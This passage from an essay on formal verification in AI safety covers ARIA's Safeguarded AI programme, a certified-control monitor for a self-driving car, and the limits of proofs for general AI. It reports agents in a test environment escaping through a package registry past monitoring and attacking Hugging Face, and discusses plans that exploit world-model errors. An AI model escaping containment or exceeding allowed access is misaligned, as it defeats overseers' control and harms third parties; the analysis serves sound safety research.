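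The programme has since moved towards software. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI for the work, because general AI systems were improving faster than he had expected and would soon be able to do most of it. Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027. It is building open-source tools that let many AI agents write models and proofs together, and its first applications are in cybersecurity.

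According to the web page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, eight projects share £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though the existing ones continue. Part of the case for cybersecurity is the success of HACMS, an earlier American programme. Attackers spent long periods trying to break into vehicles with verified components, including seL4 in a helicopter that could carry a crew, and the components withstood the attacks.

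ARIA gives speed and politics as its reasons, not a discovery that world models don't work. The programme still funds research on describing physical and uncertain systems, but its near-term applications are now mostly in code, where the added assumptions are best understood. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and part of the programme studies how people can examine them. Hatfield-Dodds also welcomes AI-written verified software, but doesn't accept it as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

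### A self-driving car with a small monitor

Some guarantees about the physical world depend on only a small part of it. *Certified Control* describes one such guarantee, that a car won't drive into an obstacle in its lane. Testing is a slow way to establish such claims. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take 275 million miles of driving to show, with 95% confidence, that self-driving cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Changing the cars' code would invalidate the test result.

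An older approach is to add a simple backup. The Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a second one, based on the control laws of the earlier 747, that keeps the aircraft within safe limits. This works if control is the hard part. In a self-driving car the hard part is perception, and a backup that has to detect obstacles independently needs perception too. A backup simple enough to verify will either brake for harmless things such as snowflakes or miss real hazards such as a motorcycle.

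Jackson and colleagues get round this by making the controller prove its case. The controller can use any software, including neural networks. Whenever it wants to drive on, it sends the monitor a certificate containing the proposed action and a selection of readings from the car's LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances by timing reflected laser light. The sensor signs its readings, so the controller can leave some out but can't invent any. The monitor then checks that:

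- every reading comes from at least the car's stopping distance away;
- the readings extend to the edges of the lane, from side to side and from bottom to top;
- the gaps between neighbouring readings are no larger than a set limit.

Each reading is evidence that nothing stood between the sensor and the point that reflected the light. If these lines of sight are close enough together, anything wider and taller than the gaps between them would have blocked one. In snow, the controller leaves out readings from snowflakes, and enough others usually remain. If it wrongly leaves out readings from a fallen branch, this creates a gap and the monitor rejects the certificate. The researchers tested both cases on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches, and the monitor's results were correct.

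The monitor has 32 lines of code. The controller's code for this task contains no machine learning but still has 2,162 lines, including the libraries it uses. The team proved by hand that the monitor makes the checks correctly, and used the solver Z3 to confirm the geometric argument for up to 100 readings. That is less rigorous than a proof in Isabelle, but a reader can check the monitor's 32 lines in an afternoon.

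| Part of the car | Must it be right for the guarantee? | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Snow filter, object recognition, route planning | No | Errors cause needless stops |
| LiDAR | Yes, inherited | A beam may pass through glass and return from the wall behind it |
| Brakes, steering and their low-level controller | Yes, inherited | The car may not do as the monitor orders |
| Stopping distance | Yes, inherited | The road may be more slippery than the figure assumes |
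| Position of the lane | Yes, inherited | The monitor may check the wrong strip of road |
| Monitor, its limits and the geometric argument | Yes, added | An obstacle may be thinner than the allowed gaps |
| Signatures on the readings | Yes, added | Someone may forge readings or reuse old ones |

For this property, verification reduces how much must be trusted. It removes the need to trust the most doubtful software in the car. Most of the remaining trust was already required, and the added assumptions are few and short.

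The physical assumptions still need to be checked. A car travelling at 15 metres per second needs about 16 metres to stop on a dry road if the coefficient of friction is 0.7, but about 57 metres on packed snow if the coefficient is 0.2. A certificate based on the dry figure would not hold in snow, the condition the snow filter was written for.

The property is also narrower than "the car is safe". The monitor can't tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it may miss a thin pole that falls between its readings. It checks the lane at one moment, so it doesn't cover a lorry approaching from beyond the stopping distance. Stopping can itself be dangerous on a motorway, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge.

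The monitor can protect the car because every command to keep driving has to pass through it. An AI system connected to the internet has many more ways to act. Kang and Kim give the example of agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment in July 2026. The agents got out through a package registry, a software download service with limited internet access, and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment, but the monitoring didn't cover that route. A proof that the monitor worked correctly wouldn't have helped unless it also showed that there was no way around the monitor.

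### Where the strong claim is most plausible

A proof improves the bound on risk when the assumptions it adds are less doubtful than the code we would otherwise have to trust. There is good evidence that this holds for CompCert's middle end and the car's snow filter. A guarantee that a general-purpose AI system never does serious harm adds assumptions that include a model of much of the world and a definition of harm. Nobody has shown that these are less doubtful than the AI system itself, and they may be just as hard to check.

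The claim that verification only moves trust seems most plausible when a proof's assumptions depend on neural networks. Dalrymple and colleagues rank a trained simulator that nobody can inspect near the bottom of their scale of world models, and don't count it as giving a high-assurance guarantee. But they include logical specifications whose basic terms, such as "person" or "injury", depend on a trained network. A proof using such a specification moves trust from the network that chooses actions to the one that interprets those terms. That could still be a gain if the second network has an easier task and people have tested it thoroughly, but the proof doesn't provide evidence of either.

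Errors in the world model are also more dangerous when an AI system searches for plans, just as faults in a proof checker are more dangerous when someone deliberately searches for them. If the system tries millions of plans and keeps one that scores well and passes verification, it may choose a plan that the model gets wrong. This can happen even if the system intends no harm, because a plan may look unusually good only because of the error.

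A proof against a poor specification does no harm if people oversee the system as they did before. But ARIA hopes that guarantees will make it safe to use AI without human oversight in work that now requires it. That would be a great benefit if the world model is right, but if it's wrong, the person who might have noticed will no longer be there. De Millo and colleagues described this as the Titanic effect in 1979.

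One partial remedy is to keep testing the world model while the system runs. Ammann's plan includes monitors that compare sensor readings with the model's predictions and raise an alarm when they disagree. A controller could then hand over to a simpler backup, as on the Boeing 777. This works for errors that cause small discrepancies before they do damage, such as when a road proves slippery at the first touch of the brakes. The alarm would come too late for an error whose first visible sign is the harm itself, as it might be with a new pathogen.
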